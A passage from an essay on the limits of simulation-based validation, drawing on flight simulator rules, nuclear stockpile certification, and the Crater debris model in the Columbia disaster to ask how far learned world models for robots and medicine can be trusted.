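The FAA's 2013 training rule required US airline pilots to practice stall and upset recovery in simulators, with compliance due by March 2019. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. A 2016 rule set standards for the simulators used for this training. The simulator must warn the instructor when the simulated aircraft leaves the range in which its aerodynamics have been validated, and a pilot who knows how the real aircraft stalls must assess the simulated stall.

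The 2016 rule applies numerical tolerances up to the angle at which the wing stalls. Beyond that angle, the simulator only has to show the correct trend through to recovery. The evidence is therefore weaker in the conditions the training is for, although practising stalls in a real airliner would be risky too. A pilot can use such a simulator to learn the right response, which is to lower the nose, but shouldn't rely on it to predict exactly how much height the aircraft will lose.

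### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, before anyone had shown that simulation could replace the tests. Until then, underground explosions had been critical to certifying that a weapon would work, according to the Government Accountability Office in *Nuclear Weapons* (2006). Confidence also relied heavily on the judgement of designers with experience of successful tests. Once testing ended, the weapons laboratories had to develop another way to judge the stockpile.

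When the United States stopped nuclear testing, its three weapons laboratories had results from more than 1,000 earlier tests. They also take sample weapons apart, test components and run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They use simulations to combine this evidence into a prediction for the whole weapon. According to a 2009 National Academies report, the laboratories' directors write to the Secretary of Energy each year on whether the stockpile is safe and reliable and whether nuclear testing needs to resume.

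#### Comparing the margin with the uncertainty

In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, by Goodwin and Juzaitis, set out a common version for Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design nuclear explosives.

The weapon's first stage, for example, has to release enough energy to set off its second stage. Suppose the second stage needs at least 100 units, and the simulation predicts 130. The margin $M$ is 30. The uncertainty $U$ covers possible errors in both figures. If $U$ is 15, then

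$$\frac{M}{U} = \frac{30}{15} = 2$$

and the first stage should still release enough energy even if the combined error is as large as the laboratory thinks plausible. If an ageing component raises the uncertainty to 40, the ratio falls to 0.75. The predicted energy is still 130 units, but the laboratory can no longer be confident that it is enough. The rule for a driverless car's stopping distance works the same way.

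A designer can also improve the ratio of margin to uncertainty without improving the simulation. The National Academies describe plans for a proposed warhead, the WR-1, in which designers started from tested designs and increased the energy of the first stage, widening the margin while limiting the uncertainty. A robot maker could similarly limit an arm's speed until the remaining simulation error is harmless.

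#### Who checks the result

Livermore and Los Alamos review each other's assessments. In 2004, the government agency that runs the laboratories asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, to review the method. The National Academies later called the method "sound and valuable". The Government Accountability Office was more critical of how the agency managed the method and concluded that the agency needed to refine it.

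Review between laboratories can catch a calculation error or an optimistic assumption, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that both laboratories share, because they use many of the same old test results. The laboratories have not been able to check their predictions against a full nuclear test since 1992. The F-35 simulator's validators also had to extrapolate to battles they couldn't stage, but they could test the whole aircraft in flight.

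Estimating $U$ is the hard part of the method. A laboratory can include a known measurement error or an uncertain property of a metal, but it can't include an effect that nobody has thought of. Omitting such an effect would make the ratio look safer than it is. Old test data reduce this danger most for weapons that still closely resemble the ones tested, so confidence should fall as parts age or designers replace them.

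### Crater and the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a block of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam had penetrated the heat-resistant tiles under the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives its equation:

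$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

The depth $p$ depends on the foam's length $L$, diameter $d$ and density $\rho_P$, and on the component of its velocity $V$ perpendicular to the tile. $V^*$ is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating, and $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density. With everything else unchanged, foam twice as long and twice as wide goes twice as deep.

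Engineers had checked the equation only against projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, because they didn't believe larger debris could hit the shuttle. The board's best estimate for the foam that hit Columbia was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest projectile tested. The larger of the two sizes the engineers entered into the equation was 640 times the volume of that projectile.

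| Input to Crater | Validated range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Velocity | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |

Three of these four inputs, the foam's speed, shape and density, were within range. The fourth, its diameter, seems only moderately too large until one calculates the volume.

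#### An alarming prediction that engineers discounted

The Crater equation predicted that the damage to Columbia would be deeper than its tiles were thick, which could have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in tests with small projectiles, and because it didn't account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

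Both reasons were true, but the first was evidence only about small projectiles. A Boeing (2003) presentation from the time of the flight says that Crater "was designed to be conservative", meaning it should overestimate damage. One slide, *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration*, also warns that foam can do significant damage once it gets through a tile's coating. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that Crater's precision outside its validated limits was unknown. Robot developers would make the same mistake if they found that a world model underrated weak policies and assumed it also underrated strong ones.

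Engineers had checked Crater against one larger strike, which was weak support for a decision that seven lives depended on. Board member Sally Ride told FlightGlobal that they had compared Crater with foam damage from an earlier shuttle flight, and that the prediction "appeared to be in the ballpark".

The foam fatally damaged the wing's leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon panels rather than tiles. For these panels, the engineers used a similar equation, calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel, and on one possible path the foam would have hit at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that the panel would survive. Some of them were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

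#### The physical evidence that came too late

NASA staff asked three times for images of Columbia in orbit so that engineers could see the wing, but the mission's managers dismissed the requests. A photograph would have replaced part of the prediction with an observation, although it might not have saved the crew.

After the Columbia accident, investigators fired foam at a test section of the wing. The impact punched a hole in it (Spaceflight Now, *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board*, 2003). The board found that NASA's tools for assessing debris damage, including Crater, were inadequate. NASA developed its standard for simulations in response to the accident.

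### What separates the cases

The table compares the five cases by how simulation was used, the evidence supporting that use, and the chance that a later physical test would expose an error.

| Case | Use | Validated range and real data | Who checked | Physical evidence still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes simulator | Narrow: whether to begin human trials | Patient and sensor data, but too little on how often hypoglycaemia occurs | The FDA | Human trials |
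| Flight simulators | Narrow: training on one type of aircraft | Extensive flight data for listed manoeuvres | The FAA, repeatedly | Supervised flights |
| Nuclear stockpile | Narrow: particular weapon designs | Many old tests, no full test since 1992 | Another laboratory and outside panels | Component experiments, but no nuclear explosion |
| Crater | Small debris, then much larger foam | Clear limits, few tests | No outside check before the decision | None before re-entry |
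| Flight 587 exercise | Recovery from steep banks in general | No flight data for the artificial roll | No specific FAA standards | Normal flights with passengers |

Crater's limits were on record, and 6 inches was plainly over the limit of 2. That didn't protect Columbia, because the team had little time and no better tool, and the program returned a number for any input. A known range protects people only if someone can reject a result from outside it and require other evidence.

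Outside approval didn't guarantee accuracy either. The FDA accepted a diabetes simulator that underestimated hypoglycaemia. The mistake was manageable because the simulation led to a supervised trial, where researchers could check the prediction against patients' measured glucose. Columbia's crew had no comparable protection. An airline pilot who had learned the wrong response in a simulator might not discover the mistake until flying with passengers on board.

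What the simulation replaced also matters. The diabetes simulator replaced test animals, which are imperfect substitutes for people. Flight simulators replaced training flights, but manufacturers still have to fly a new aircraft before authorities certify it. Neither is a precedent for selling a machine that has run only in simulation. Simulation of the nuclear stockpile is a closer precedent, but the weapons' designers had data from decades of full tests, and political leaders had ruled out further ones.

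These five well-known cases can't show how much each condition contributes, and they are better evidence of how reliance on simulation can go wrong than of how often it does. Columbia and Flight 587 are famous because people died, while a simulator that misleads its users without causing a disaster may never be investigated. The stockpile's record is also hard to judge, because no one has seen the outcome that its simulations predict.

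### How far the comparison carries to learned environments

The diabetes simulator has separate equations for different parts of the body. When its developers learned that it predicted too little hypoglycaemia, they could add the missing effect to the equation for glucose uptake and compare the new version with patient data. A video model has no equation for how a mug slips from a gripper. Its developers can add recordings of slipping mugs and retrain it, but this may also change how it predicts boxes and towels, so they have to retest those too.

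Known physics or biology also helps engineers extrapolate, but only within limits. In the simulation of the jammed insulin pump, the virtual patient's glucose fell into a range where the 2008 equations underestimated the effect of insulin. The predicted 37.5 minutes may therefore have been too long, even though every equation described a known process.

Crater and flight simulators also partly summarize data, as learned environments do. The constant 0.0195 in Crater came from experiments, and a flight simulator relies on tables of measured aerodynamic forces. Both can fail badly outside the range of their data. A learned environment could be trusted on the same basis as a flight simulator, with measured agreement on a fixed list of tasks, regular rechecks and an outside authority.

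It would be harder to say where that trust ends for a video model. An engineer can check Crater's inputs against a short list of limits. A video model's input is a set of images and actions, which may be unfamiliar because of a reflection, a new kind of handle or an unusual sequence of movements. The FAA's warning for instructors works because engineers can define an aircraft's validated range by a few quantities, such as the angle at which the air meets the wing. No one has a similarly short list of quantities that would define the validated range of a video model in a kitchen.

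Learned environments also change faster than aircraft. An airline can use the same flight-test data for decades because the aircraft stays much the same, which helps justify the cost of collecting it. A robot developer may replace both the policy and the world model several times a year, so its data from real trials goes out of date much sooner.

Medicine offers a more direct comparison because researchers are now building patient simulators that learn from medical records and images. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) screened 1,455 bibliographic records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. Most of the current evidence uses past data, covers a single task or comes from work that has not reached patients. Fan and colleagues warn that as models get better at generating patient futures, they can more easily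 produce ones that look plausible but are clinically wrong.

A patient model learned from medical records could have the same action-coverage gap as a driving model. Doctors seldom give a patient ten times the normal dose of insulin, so their records contain few examples of the effects. The FDA's acceptance of the UVA/Padova simulator is a useful precedent for the procedure, which involved a narrow use, comparisons with patients, and human trials afterwards. But it is not evidence that a learned model would correctly predict a patient's response to a treatment that its training data barely cover.
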